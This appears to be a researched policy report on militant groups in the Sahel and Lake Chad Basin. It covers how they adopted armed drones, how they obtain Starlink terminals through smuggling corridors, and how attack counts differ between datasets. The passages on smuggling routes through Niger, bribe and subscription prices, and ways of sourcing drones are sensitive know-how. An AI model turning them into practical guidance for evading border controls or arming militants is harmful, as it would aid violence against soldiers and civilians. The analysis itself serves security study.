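The first deadly attack on record came on 14 April 2024, when drones in Mali killed ten Dozo, traditional hunters who fight as a militia. Milnes and Lyammouri only suspect that JNIM was responsible.

The Sollé attack is missing from the 2025 paper's timeline, which has no entries between September 2023 and April 2024, but the same analysts include it in their 2026 study. They took at least 18 months to add an attack on a regular army unit, so they could easily have missed a failed attempt against a village militia.

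Between 25 and 27 July 2024, a Tuareg-led rebel coalition known by its French initials, CSP-DPA, surrounded a column of Malian troops and Wagner mercenaries at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border. The coalition, which became part of the FLA later that year, claimed to have killed 84 mercenaries and 47 soldiers, a toll The Point reports for the whole battle. JNIM said it had killed 50 Wagner men in an ambush nearby, and each group claimed the victory, according to the Long War Journal (2024). Nobody has separated deaths caused by drones from deaths in the ground fighting. Milnes and Lyammouri list "several dozen killed" beside the drone attack in their timeline, which could lead readers to attribute far more deaths to drones than the evidence supports.

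The date of the coalition's first armed drone attack is also uncertain. Stratfor's *Mali* (2024) reports that the coalition claimed its first use of drones on 11 September, against an army camp at Goundam in the Timbuktu region, where the attack reportedly damaged a wall. If the coalition had used armed drones in its greatest victory in July, it would have had every reason to say so at once, yet it apparently waited six weeks. Lyammouri and Milnes, Dass and the Institute for Security Studies all accept July, however, and the choice of date does not change the order of the four groups' attacks. By 4 October rebels had reportedly made four more drone attacks on camps at Timbuktu, Léré and Goundam.

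ISWAP's attack on Wajiroko began at about two in the morning and combined four drones carrying locally made grenades with a conventional ground assault. The Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones* called it the first known use of drones in combat by a terrorist group in the region. The claim refers to the Lake Chad Basin and would be wrong for the Sahel, where JNIM had attacked with drones at Bandiagara 15 months earlier and at Sollé 11 months earlier.

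Wajiroko may not have been the first armed drone attack, even around Lake Chad. GenTech News' *Nigerian Army Confirms Boko Haram Uses Armed Drones* quotes the army's commander in the north-east, Major General Abdulsalam Abubakar, as saying Boko Haram had used armed drones since November 2024. He named no incident, and Nigerian officers often use "Boko Haram" for both factions, so either ISWAP or JAS could have carried out any earlier attack. Wajiroko is the earliest attack with a reported place, date and casualty count.

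### Why scouting came first

JNIM used drones to film about five years before it used them to attack. For ISWAP the interval is about six years, if the army's 2018 claim was correct. Both intervals could be longer if earlier surveillance flights went unrecorded, or shorter if earlier attacks did. The usual explanations for the delay are supply, skill, need and contact with more experienced groups.

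Supply explains little of the delay in arming drones. A group already filming with a quadcopter had one it could try to arm, and a single experimental attack on a village militia did not require a stockpile. Drones did become cheaper and easier to obtain, as Dass argues, but supply matters more once attacks become regular. Lyammouri and Milnes think that a shortage of drones, more than a lack of ability, now limits the damage these groups do, because training and attacks both use drones up.

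All the estimates of how long it takes to acquire the skill are much shorter than the delay. Lyammouri and Milnes put the preparation for JNIM's first attack at about three months. They had no direct evidence and inferred this from Ukrainian training data, adjusted for conditions in the Sahel. The Tuareg coalition's spokesman said it had trained a dedicated team over ten months. Former ISWAP members told the Institute for Security Studies in 2023 that trials were already under way, so at least a year probably passed between the trials and the attack. Most of these groups also had long experience with explosives. Lack of skill can account for a year or two of the delay, and perhaps for the failures at Bandiagara.

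Lack of need better explains why groups did not arm their drones in the early years. Aerial footage made good propaganda, and researchers quoted by the Institute for Security Studies argue that a rebel drone undermines a state's claim to control its own airspace. Scouting with drones also made existing weapons more effective. The assault on Tessit, in which drones reportedly directed other weapons, killed 42 soldiers, while ISWAP's four armed drones at Wajiroko helped to injure five. It is impossible to know how much the drones contributed to the deaths at Tessit, but a commander comparing the two uses would have had little reason to risk losing a camera drone by arming it.

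Several analysts think armed groups had more need for armed drones once governments began to strike from the air. Ibrahim Yahaya Ibrahim of the International Crisis Group told Dass that state drones had badly affected armed groups in Mali and elsewhere, which may have pushed them to respond in kind. This explanation fits the timing in Burkina Faso, which bought Turkish armed drones in late 2022, about a year before the attack at Sollé. It fits badly elsewhere, since JNIM's first target was a militia with no air force, and Nigeria already had armed drones in 2018, six years before Wajiroko. The Institute for Security Studies also suggests a more local motive in Burkina Faso, where towns had dug trenches to keep out JNIM's motorcycles.

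Contact with experienced groups best explains the timing of ISWAP's move to armed drones. Dass cites a July 2025 UN report that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad Basin in late 2024 to help acquire, assemble and deploy drones. ISWAP attacked Wajiroko in the same period, and former fighters interviewed by the Institute for Security Studies also described Islamic State trainers. The researcher Vincent Foucher told Deutsche Welle (2025) that the armed drones were part of this transfer, though he considered them symbolic and no "game-changer". Videos and manuals had been available for years without leading to an attack, so in-person instruction may have mattered more than the information. The trainers cannot be the whole cause, since ISWAP had begun its drone trials before they came.

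This explanation fails for JNIM. Morais Figueiredo thinks al-Qaeda may have shared its knowledge with the group, but gives no example. The person usually suggested as its teacher is Colonel Hussein Ghulam, a Tuareg commander linked to drone operations, who joined JNIM in mid-2024. JNIM had already carried out drone attacks at Bandiagara and Sollé by then, so he may have improved its drone operations but did not start them.

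The Tuareg coalition's foreign contacts are disputed. According to Kyiv Post, a Telegram channel linked to Wagner claimed that Ukraine had brought at least two groups of rebels to the country to learn to fly drones. The rebels' spokesman denied receiving help from any foreign power, including Ukraine. In another Kyiv Post report, Ukrainian military intelligence hinted that it had given the rebels "necessary information" before Tinzaouaten, but did not mention drones. Each party had an interest in its version, since Wagner could blame a state for its defeat, Ukraine could take credit for Russian losses, and the rebels could present the victory as their own. If the ten months of training the spokesman described ended at Tinzaouaten, they began around September 2023, the month of JNIM's first drone attack, although he also denied that JNIM had supplied the drones.

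Dass suggests that passive use of drones, such as surveillance, may be a sign of future attacks, but it is a weak guide to when they will come. Al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia, had used drones for surveillance since at least 2018, but as of October 2025 Dass had found no armed drone attack by the group. The Tuareg coalition has no documented period of scouting with drones before it began attacking with them.

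### Smuggling and import controls

Nigeria requires anyone who imports a drone to obtain an end-user certificate from the Office of the National Security Adviser. The rule works where cargo passes through customs, but much of ISWAP's supply does not. ADF (2026) cites a report in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times that fighters in Sambisa and the Timbuktu Triangle, in north-eastern Nigeria, had acquired 35 drones through Lake Chad. Former fighters told the Institute for Security Studies that the group relied on smuggling routes and arms-trafficking networks and adapted ordinary commercial drones. The institute's researchers had earlier found that civilian and military collaborators helped ISWAP obtain supplies, so some goods may well have passed through checkpoints with the guards' help.

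Smuggling is only one source of drones. ISWAP announced in September 2020 that it had captured a drone, probably a common Chinese model, during an attack on Nigerian forces. JNIM claimed a captured drone in Burkina Faso in May 2023. The Islamic State sent ISWAP money, some of it for equipment, but Morais Figueiredo found no evidence that it shipped any itself. In much of the Sahel, buyers hardly need a smuggler until the last stage of the journey, because shops in West Africa sell small drones for farming and for filming events. A drone also fits easily into a bag or under a load of legal goods.

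This makes national import rules easy to evade. Nigeria can refuse a certificate for a drone landing in Lagos, but it cannot stop a trader buying one legally in a neighbouring country and carrying it across Lake Chad. In May 2022 the African Union's Peace and Security Council called on member states to regulate the purchase and use of drones. Researchers at the Institute for Security Studies have since suggested modelling regional rules on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among exporting states on goods with both civilian and military uses. Export controls could slow bulk orders, but thirty-five drones is a tiny number compared with the civilian trade, and rules strict enough to catch so few would also burden farmers and film crews.

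After the Wajiroko attack, the Nigerian authorities banned drone flights, citing security. The ban lets soldiers treat any unidentified drone as hostile, but it doesn't remove the drones already in ISWAP's camps. Nobody can say with confidence which supply routes matter most. Morais Figueiredo found very little public information on how groups acquire drones, and the best of it came from former fighters and abductees. In 2025, Milnes and Lyammouri were still urging governments to record the serial numbers of recovered drones, the first step in tracing a drone to the shop that sold it.

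## Satellite internet, 2023 to 2026

Messaging apps need a connection, and much of the territory where these groups operate has no working phone masts, in some places because fighters destroyed them. Satellite phones had long worked there, but they were expensive. In 2023 Nigeria became the first African country with service from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, and within about 18 months several armed groups in the region had terminals.

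### How Starlink differs from older satellite phones

Older services, including the phones of the Emirati company Thuraya, use satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Each satellite stays over the same spot, so very few can cover a continent, but a question and its answer together travel about 144,000 kilometres, which takes a radio signal roughly half a second. Starlink's satellites fly at about 550 kilometres, which cuts the travel time to less than a hundredth of a second. Each one crosses the sky in minutes, so the service needs thousands of them. SpaceX launched the first 60 in 2019 and had more than 7,100 in orbit by March 2025, according to *The shadow constellation*, a May 2025 study by the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC).

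The difference in speed matters more. ISWAP used to rely on a Thuraya Wi-Fi router. *Dark Signals* (Sicolo, 2024) gives its speed as 60 kilobits per second and its range as 30 metres. Starlink in Niger offers up to 200 megabits per second, over 3,000 times as fast. A ten-megabyte video takes about 22 minutes to download over the Thuraya router and less than a second at Starlink's top speed.

Starlink is also cheap by local standards. A subscription in Niger costs about €37 a month, while the state-owned operator charges €84 for a 2-megabit connection. GI-TOC gives no Thuraya prices, but a trafficker in the Agadez region told its researchers that Starlink was "much more practical and affordable".

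A satellite phone is still easier to carry because it fits in a pocket and has its own battery, whereas a Starlink kit has a dish, a base, a router, cables and a power supply. But the kit creates a Wi-Fi network, so everyone in a camp can use the phones and apps they already have. The trafficker said it had been difficult to contact someone in town with Thuraya, but now "it's easy to call ...".

A Starlink kit also bypasses the local phone company. An army can ask that company which mast a caller is using, or order it to switch off, as Nigeria's did in 2013. According to the *Satellite Regulatory Playbook* (2026) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, older satellite operators mostly sold capacity to intermediaries that ran the ground equipment and dealt with users, so a regulator usually had a business within reach. Starlink's customers deal directly with SpaceX, which runs the terminals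 from the United States.

### Which groups have terminals

GI-TOC's researchers interviewed dealers, traffickers, customs officers, police and security officials, mostly in Niger and mostly in February 2025. The researchers link JNIM, ISSP, ISWAP and the FLA to Starlink, but their evidence varies widely in quality.

| Group | Earliest dated evidence | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM | June 2024 | Its own video from the Gao region, in which a kit appears |
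| ISSP | June 2024 | Possibly the same kit, if JNIM captured it |
| FLA's predecessor | July 2024 | A leader's account of the battle of Tinzaouaten |
| Boko Haram, faction unclear | 2024 | A kit that Nigerian forces recovered |
| ISWAP | 2024 | Seizures mentioned by a source close to the regional force |

The separatists' use is the best documented. In August 2024, a few weeks after the battle of Tinzaouaten, a leader told GI-TOC that his coalition had used Starlink there to keep scattered units in secure contact and post updates on social media. He had an interest in making his side look capable. But Nsaibia, by then a senior analyst at ACLED, told Musk Watch, a newsletter about Elon Musk's businesses, that the FLA is "very prolific" with Starlink. He said it also distributes terminals to others, which puts the movement close to routine use.

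The JNIM video is harder to interpret. According to GI-TOC, JNIM uses it to claim an operation against an ISSP commander at Fitili, and the kit was among the items JNIM recovered. The Washington Times (2025), summarising a report in Le Monde, says the newspaper noticed a Starlink device mounted on a white tripod. The North Africa Post, summarising the same investigation, describes fighters using the dish during combat operations. If all three accounts concern one video and GI-TOC's is right, the footage shows that ISSP had a terminal and JNIM took it, but not that JNIM used one. Better evidence of use comes from JNIM informants, who told Nsaibia that the technology had improved the group's communications and intelligence.

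For Niger, GI-TOC reports that security forces confiscated devices during operations against JNIM and ISSP in the western regions of Tillabéri and Tahoua. This seems to rest on one March 2025 interview with a representative of the domestic intelligence service, the Direction de la Surveillance du Territoire, and GI-TOC doesn't say how many devices were confiscated or when. Ouédraogo's later *Star Wars in the Sahel* describes this more firmly, saying that GI-TOC "documents multiple Starlink seizures" in the two regions, and The Washington Times mistakenly attributes the seizures to Nigeria. Much of the press coverage of jihadists and Starlink goes back to the GI-TOC study, so there are far more articles than independent observations.

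Around Lake Chad, a source close to the multinational force told GI-TOC on 2 February 2025 that the force had seized numerous devices from ISWAP in 2024 and 2025, so the 2025 seizures fall within about a month. In *Starlink Becomes Communication Tool of Choice for Sahel Terrorists* (2025), ADF Magazine reports that Nigerian troops took satellite equipment from Boko Haram in July 2025 and infers that the group was using Starlink from the Sambisa forest. ISWAP had taken that forest from JAS, so the users may have been ISWAP fighters.

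The largest seizure figure is also the least certain. In May 2026 Brigadier General Beyidi Martins, who commands the army sector covering Yobe State and parts of southern Borno, said his troops had seized more than 400 Starlink devices. He qualified the figure with "I think so far, within this sector", according to First Daily's *Army Seizes 400 Starlink Devices Used By Terrorists In North East*. PRNigeria's *How Troops Seized 400 Starlink Devices, Killed 250 Terrorists in North-East Operations* (2026) describes the devices as "allegedly used" by Boko Haram and ISWAP. Starlink is legal in Nigeria, so some may have belonged to traders or ordinary customers. Peoples Gazette's *Troops arrest suspected terrorist logistics suppliers in Borno* (2026) makes a much smaller and more believable claim, that soldiers arrested six suspected suppliers on 19 July 2026 and recovered 202 cartons of herbicide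 and one Starlink set.

ADF says that images of armed groups with Starlink have appeared on social media since 2023, but doesn't name the groups. The adoption lag is at most 18 months, counting from when Starlink went on sale in Nigeria to the June 2024 video. The count doesn't start at the first launch of Starlink satellites in 2019, about five years before the video, because for most of that time nobody could buy the service in Africa. JNIM took about five years to go from filming with drones to attacking with them. Starlink didn't need such a long trial period, since anyone who can set up a home router can probably set up a kit. ISWAP was also replacing a slow satellite connection with a fast one.

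### Smuggling routes and prices

GI-TOC describes three corridors for trafficking satellite internet kits. The southern one starts in the northern Nigerian cities of Kano and Maiduguri and runs through Maradi and Zinder in southern Niger, where traffickers store kits in warehouses and homes. From there the kits go west to Tillabéri and Tahoua, or through Niamey to Ménaka, where ISSP is strong, and Gao, where the buyers include a JNIM unit. The eastern corridor passes through Diffa to Chad, and nomadic traders and boatmen supply ISWAP and others around Lake Chad. In the north, Tuareg and Tebu networks bring kits from south-western Libya to Agadez, and some of the kits go on to Tinzaouaten, on Mali's border with Algeria. Nsaibia adds that the FLA gets much of its equipment through Mauritania and Algeria.

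A trafficker in Maradi said the police let satellite internet kits through for small bribes. A customs officer at Aderbissinat, south of Agadez, said hundreds of kits had gone through before officers understood what they were.

Traffickers charged €396 to €609 to smuggle each kit, including €30 to €45 for bribes. They charged another €75 to €120 a month for the subscription, two to three times the legal price in Niger. The first year therefore cost roughly €1,300 to €2,050 per terminal, excluding the kit itself. JNIM's yearly income from stolen cattle in one Malian district would cover that for more than 300 terminals, so cost is unlikely to have slowed adoption much.

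The traffickers also keep control of their customers' accounts and collect payment through intermediaries, because many buyers have no bank account. SpaceX may therefore see a trafficker's account but know nothing about the person using the terminal.

### The legal position in each country

| Country | Position up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | In service since 2023. Subscriber checks extended to satellite providers in August 2025 |
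| Niger | Five-year licence in November 2024, service from 13 March 2025. Every device needs government registration |
| Chad | Approval in November 2024, operator licence in March 2025. Users must give their identity and equipment serial numbers |
| Mali | Ban in March 2024, lifted for six months in October 2024. Later position unclear |
| Burkina Faso | No approval by June 2025. Later position unclear |
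| Benin | Licensed |
| Cameroon | Restrictions on unlicensed use since 2024 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Approved in July 2026 |
| Senegal | Authorised in November 2025, licence provisionally suspended in September 2026 |

GI-TOC dates legalisation in Niger and Chad to March 2025, when Niger's service began and Chad signed the operator's licence. *Security Risks of Centralized Satellite Internet in Junta-Led Sahel States* (Mustapha, 2026) records that both governments had announced their decisions the previous November. Niger had left the application pending since 2021. In the meantime, many Nigeriens subscribed through Nigeria, and the delay helped the illegal market grow.

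Mali's government banned Starlink on 20 March 2024, arguing that uncontrolled use could help terrorist groups, and planned to dismantle the kits already in place. In October it allowed imports and sales for six months while it built a platform to register users and equipment, according to SenePlus' *Le pouvoir malien lève l'interdiction des kits Starlink*. That period ended in April 2025. Neither Mustapha, writing in February 2026, nor *Starlink en Afrique* (Noude 2026), a country-by-country survey from late November, reports what replaced it.

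Ouédraogo expected Burkina Faso to approve the service by the end of 2025. On 25 November 2026 the country's customs service announced that it had seized 181 drones, military equipment and Starlink terminals at Ouagadougou airport. The seizure does not show whether Burkina Faso had approved the service, because customs officers in Niger also seized kits after their government had licensed it.

Some disputes further south and west are about licensing rather than security. Senegal's Supreme Court provisionally suspended Starlink's licence after Sonatel, the national telecoms company, complained about its terms, according to allAfrica's *La Cour suprême suspend provisoirement la licence accordée à Starlink au Sénégal* (2026). In April 2026, the Central African Republic, which borders Chad and Cameroon, suspended Starlink roaming kits bought abroad but invited their owners to apply for approval,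 according to Space in Africa's *Central African Republic Suspends Unauthorised Starlink Roaming Kits*. Côte d'Ivoire has approved Starlink, which opens another legal market next to Mali and Burkina Faso, according to Telecompaper's *Cote d'Ivoire approves Starlink launch, Cybastion data centre at US diplomatic visit*.

### Whether legalisation reduced smuggling

Nobody has counted smuggled kits before and after legalisation, so its effect on smuggling is unknown. GI-TOC's evidence that seizures continued in Niger "after legalization" is the account of a customs officer in Zinder, who said in February 2025 that his service had received no instructions and still treated kits as contraband. That was after the licence but before the service opened. His account shows that the government had not told its border staff about the new rule, but it cannot show what happened to smuggling once Nigeriens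 could subscribe at home.

Legalisation should draw ordinary customers away from traffickers, who charge at least twice the legal price. But armed groups also pay to stay off a government register, and GI-TOC and Mustapha both expect the illegal trade to keep supplying them. Nigeria's experience supports this view. ISWAP and Boko Haram obtained terminals there when the service was already legal, and Nigeria's legal market became a main source of kits for neighbouring countries.

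Mali's ban was no more effective. In an October 2024 communiqué that Mustapha cites, the government admitted that kits already sold still worked and "can be in bad hands".

### What the provider can do

A government can stop shops from selling terminals, but only SpaceX can disable them. The company can refuse to register a customer, disable a single terminal, or block service throughout an area, which GI-TOC calls ring-fencing. A licence gives a state some influence over these choices. Haba (2026) explains in *Peut-on ignorer les implications sécuritaires de la « starlinkisation » du réseau Internet africain?* that a government can require registration and threaten to suspend the company. He doubts that it could make SpaceX hand over communications data, as it could a local phone company.

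SpaceX has shown that it can disable smuggled kits remotely. From 1 January 2026 it disabled every terminal in Uganda, where it had no licence and people had brought in kits from Kenya and Rwanda. Tech Labari's *Starlink Disables All Terminals in Uganda Amid Regulatory Crackdown* (2026) reports that the company told the regulator it had used a "service restriction tool". The block worked without anyone having to find the kits, but it cut off all their owners alike.

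The war in Ukraine is a closer comparison because the users there were soldiers. In 2022 Musk reportedly ordered a shutdown around Kherson while Ukrainian forces were advancing. Ouédraogo writes that it affected at least 100 terminals and disrupted Ukrainian troops, drones and artillery. Early in 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces. In *Avec Starlink, l'impact démesuré d'Elon Musk*, Paul (2026) writes that this deprived Moscow of a crucial resource. Cutting off one army while keeping the other connected requires some way to tell their terminals apart.

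In the Sahel, the main difficulty is telling armed groups' terminals from civilian ones. A terminal near Gao on a trafficker's account could belong to JNIM, a gold trader or a clinic. If Niger and Chad complete their registers, SpaceX could leave registered terminals on and block the rest, but this would also cut off every civilian who had not registered. If the army passed the details of a seized kit to SpaceX, the company might also be able to identify the trafficker's account and, through it, other terminals.

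None of the studies and reports on the region describes SpaceX disabling a terminal because a Sahelian armed group was using it. Ouédraogo says that the company rarely disables service and that outsiders find it hard to track when it does, so it may have acted without announcing it. SpaceX did not answer Musk Watch's request for comment. Noude reports that Musk wrote during the Iran war that connecting a terminal to a weapons system breaks the commercial terms of use, and that the company cuts off access as soon as it finds out. The rule as he stated it would not cover a commander sending WhatsApp messages.

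SpaceX can close Starlink accounts, much as the provider of a hosted AI model can close its users' accounts. This power has had little visible effect on these groups because SpaceX would first have to identify their accounts.

### Clinics, aid agencies and other civilians

The same terminals connect people whom phone companies never reached or no longer serve. Ouédraogo found that schools and provincial offices in Niger had them months before the government's authorisation, and that clinics, aid organisations, journalists and traders in the region also use the service. Sicolo's *The dual role of satellite internet in fragile contexts* describes doctors elsewhere using satellite links for remote diagnosis where there is no resident physician. In an earlier case, when fighting cut landlines and mobile networks in northern Mali, satellite equipment helped more than 4,200 refugees contact their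 families and kept aid workers in touch with their headquarters, according to UN-SPIDER's *Astrium provides satellite communication*.

Few households own a Starlink terminal. Starlink had 300,000 subscribers in Africa in June 2026, 64 per cent of them in Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Zambia, according to WardheerNews' *Starlink's expansion across 30 African countries sparks debate over digital sovereignty* (2026). Blocking the service would hurt more people than the subscriber count suggests, because a clinic's or a shop's connection may serve a whole village.

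The army shut down the phone networks at the start of Sudan's war, and its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, used Starlink to get around the shutdown, according to Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026). Civilians also came to depend on unlicensed terminals, and the warring sides profited from access to them. In May 2024, 94 humanitarian and human rights organisations warned that cutting off Starlink would disproportionately harm civilians and aid workers.

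GI-TOC expects ring-fencing to cause the same problem in the Sahel, where it might temporarily disrupt an armed group but would leave civilians resentful. The shutdown at Boni supports this, since it cut off residents but not fighters.

Mustapha argues that under military governments, registration can serve domestic control as well as counterinsurgency. Niger's communications minister has declared customers solely responsible for how their connection is used, including by anyone they share it with, which could make a teacher or nurse reluctant to give out the Wi-Fi password.

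### Effects on other technologies

Starlink's best-supported effect is on messaging. Traffickers and an FLA leader both describe using it for this, and a terminal lets groups in remote areas use WhatsApp and Telegram where they previously could not. For the same reason, it could plausibly help groups publish videos faster. The FLA's leader said his coalition posted updates during the battle of Tinzaouaten, but no one has measured whether JNIM's or ISSP's videos appear sooner than they used to.

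Experts disagree about whether Starlink makes the groups more dangerous. Obasesam Okoi, a researcher on technology and conflict in Africa, told Musk Watch that it had "radically shifted the balance of power" by letting JNIM plan with live maps and encrypted messages. Nsaibia doubts that Starlink has profoundly changed the conflict. He notes that JNIM overran a base of more than 400 soldiers at Djibo, in northern Burkina Faso, in 2023, before the earliest dated evidence that it had a terminal. Starlink is therefore not needed to explain the group's big attacks of 2025, although better communication may have made them easier to organise.

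The link between Starlink and drones is mostly inferred. After the Ouagadougou seizure, Noude (2026), in *ce que l'on sait des 181 drones et des terminaux Starlink saisis*, suggested that the terminals could have connected the drones, but noted that customs had reported no link between them. Saleck (2026) reported for the Mauritanian news site Al-Akhbar that customs also did not say who was importing the goods. An ordinary camera drone takes its commands by radio from a handheld controller and needs no internet connection. One JNIM informant told Nsaibia that the group used Starlink to detect aircraft, but admitted that he had only heard this and did not know how it worked.

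Sicolo's 2024 article connects satellite internet with AI-made propaganda, but its example, a guide to chatbots from an al-Qaeda affiliate, has no stated connection to a satellite terminal or to the Sahel. Former Boko Haram members have described using chatbots. Hosted chatbots need an internet connection, which a satellite terminal could have provided in a camp. An open-weight model needs a connection only for the download. A five-gigabyte model file would take more than a week to download over ISWAP's old Thuraya router and less than four minutes over Starlink at full speed. None of the studies of Starlink in the region reports that an armed group has downloaded an open-weight model.

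## The growth of armed drone use, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, JNIM, the Tuareg separatists and ISWAP had all attacked with drones, but none had done so often. Over the next two years, JNIM alone carried out more than 170 drone attacks, and the separatists, by then part of the FLA, sent about 25 drones against a single airport. The most detailed account of this growth is the July 2026 study by Lyammouri and Milnes for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

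### The 245 incidents

Lyammouri and Milnes collected 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Nigeria, Togo, Benin and Cameroon between 1 September 2023 and 3 July 2026. They drew on ACLED, the press, think-tank papers, posts by independent analysts and the groups' own releases. They had an AI model break each reported attack down into variables according to set rules, and checked the inconsistencies it flagged. Where the reports gave no figure for the number of drones or the pilot's skill, they estimated a range from other cases in the region and from Ukrainian data. The dataset therefore mixes reported facts with estimates, and the estimates matter most for claims about skill.

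About 169 of the incidents, or 69 per cent, struck fixed sites, a broad category that includes militia camps, police posts and any army position as well as air bases. The share was 77 per cent among milestones, meaning a group's first documented use of a type of drone, munition or tactic. Every milestone in the six months to July 2026 struck a fixed site, but there were only three, at Niamey, Gao and Kidal.

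They also found that 32 per cent of attacks fell between April and June, compared with 23 per cent in the four rainy-season months, and they advise armies to prepare before April. Part of this gap is probably due to when data collection stopped. Attacks were becoming more frequent, and the data end on 3 July 2026, so they include the 2026 hot season but almost none of the rainy season that followed.

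A year earlier, Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) had counted just over two dozen confirmed incidents in the Sahel, and ADF reports that 82 per cent of them came between March and June 2025. The tenfold rise to 245 overstates a year's growth because many of the added cases are older attacks. The first count included only about five incidents before March 2025. In the second, 3 per cent of the pilots whose skill could be assessed in 2024 were rated advanced, which requires at least 29 attacks that year unless single attacks were divided between skill levels. The later study also covers Nigeria, but ISWAP had barely begun its drone attacks in 2024, so most of the extra 2024 cases must come from better searching in the Sahel.

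### Why the totals differ

ACLED's newest figures, which run to mid-November 2026, appear in a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. Older ACLED figures differ from one another, though some are only days apart. *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026) attributed over 100 cases of "drone violence" since 2023 to JNIM. Nine days later, Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026), reposted by Dutch Caribbean News, gave 89 uses to the end of 2025, 69 of them attacks. In October, *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) put the group's armed strikes at fewer than ten in 2024 and about 80 in 2025.

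| Published by | Period | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milnes and Lyammouri | September 2023 to June 2025 | Sahelian groups | Just over two dozen incidents |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | September 2023 to 3 July 2026 | All groups, seven countries | 245 incidents |
| ACLED, in Al Jazeera | 2023 to 2025 | JNIM | 89 uses, 69 of them attacks |
| ACLED, in Noude | 2025 only | JNIM | About 80 attacks |
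| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | JNIM | 187 attacks |
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | JNIM, FLA and its predecessors | 235 attacks |
| ACLED, in Serwat | 2024 to early February 2026 | ISWAP | 16 incidents, 10 of them attacks |
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | 2024 to mid-November 2026 | ISWAP | 15 attacks |

The two counts of JNIM drone attacks, about 80 in 2025 alone and 69 in the three years to the end of 2025, are inconsistent. ACLED adds events as reports reach it, so the later figure of 80 probably includes attacks found after the first count, though the two may also define an attack differently. A drone that scouts for a ground assault, crashes on the way or is shot down is a drone incident but not necessarily a drone attack, and ACLED separates the two. Lyammouri and Milnes call their 245 cases "incidents"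 in some places and "strikes" in others, so it is hard to tell how many involved only a camera.

The totals also depend on the area and dates covered. ACLED's counts of attacks by JNIM, the FLA and ISWAP add up to 250 by mid-November, barely more than the Policy Center's 245 by early July, although ACLED's cover over four more months. The Policy Center includes attacks by other groups, notably ISSP. Incident counts are a poor guide to the number of drones used, since the attack on Gao with 25 drones counts as one incident.

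For trends, it is safer to compare ACLED's figures only with each other. If JNIM made about 80 attacks in 2025, it made about 100 in the first ten and a half months of 2026; if it made only 69 up to the end of 2025, it made 118 in the same period of 2026. Either way, its monthly rate rose from between five and seven to between nine and eleven. Attacks kept increasing in 2026, but much more slowly than in 2025, when they increased at least eightfold by Noude's figures.

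### JNIM's spread and plateau

JNIM first attacked with FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, in February 2025 at Djibo in northern Burkina Faso. In April it hit a Togolese military outpost at Djignandjoaga. Togo was the third country where it had used armed drones. Lyammouri and Milnes class the April attack as JNIM's first kamikaze strike, in which the drone flew into its target and exploded instead of dropping explosives and returning. By June 2025 the group was operating drones across several borders, over a wider area than any other armed group in the region.

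Some of the assaults in those months were extremely deadly. ADF attributes the deaths of 41 Malian soldiers at Dioura in May to a drone strike, and its list of drone attacks includes the assault on a base at Boulikessi that killed more than 100. It does not separate deaths caused by drones from deaths caused by gunmen, and the Boulikessi toll is far higher than that of most drone attacks in the region. Nsaibia told the BBC that most of JNIM's drone attacks in Mali and Burkina Faso were on soldiers and allied militias, but that some struck markets in communities the group considered loyal to the government (*How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*).

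Lyammouri and Milnes argue that JNIM's capabilities stopped advancing after mid-2025. The group kept up the highest rate of attacks in the region but showed no new capability in over a year, and it relied increasingly on dropping explosives. They think this choice made sense because a drone that drops its load can be reused.

Some reporters evidently use "kamikaze" for any drone that carries explosives, which makes reports of kamikaze attacks harder to check. ADF dates JNIM's first kamikaze attack to 2023, although the drone at Bandiagara dropped its explosives. The Institute for Security Studies reported over a dozen kamikaze strikes in Burkina Faso between February and early July 2025, but Serwat wrote in February 2026 that JNIM does not tend to carry out such attacks. Lyammouri and Milnes did not count two reported cases from March 2025 as kamikaze attacks because the accounts did not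 make clear whether the drones had flown into their targets.

Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that JNIM had increased its kamikaze strikes in 2026, though their Reuters article does not say in which months. In September, the Ivorian news site Fratmat.info reported a kamikaze attack on a drone base at Sévaré, in central Mali, and attributed it to JNIM, but gave no details of the damage. On 28 September, JNIM used drones to open an ambush near Niono before its fighters attacked on the ground, and local sources reported at least four Russian deaths. These events are compatible with a plateau in capability, since JNIM could already do these things in the spring of 2025. They do not fit well with a growing preference for dropping explosives, unless that preference changed after the dataset closed in July.

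JNIM also continued to film with drones. It overran the military camp at Kouakourou on 18 July 2026 and shot down one of three helicopters that arrived the next day. ACLED notes that the group released drone footage of the wreck.

### The FLA's faster advance

The FLA's predecessor began drone attacks ten months after JNIM, but the movement progressed much faster. In February 2025 it attacked Tessalit airport with a larger Chinese-made drone and announced a dedicated drone unit, the only one a Sahelian armed group has publicly acknowledged. In June it used an FPV drone with an anti-armour warhead against a convoy of Africa Corps, the Russian paramilitary force that replaced Wagner in Mali. In September and October it struck sites at Tessalit and Kidal from which the Malian army controlled its Turkish-made drones. Pro-government sources disputed the damage at Tessalit. ACLED's figures imply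 only 48 attacks by the FLA and its predecessor up to mid-November 2026, about a quarter of JNIM's total, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of what a group can do.

Foreign training is the most likely reason for the difference. After the battle at Tinzaouaten, the separatists' spokesman denied receiving help from any foreign power. In November 2026 the FLA's spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained the separatists in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, some ten months before the battle. The admission is credible because it takes some credit away from the FLA and fits the ten months of preparation the movement had described earlier.

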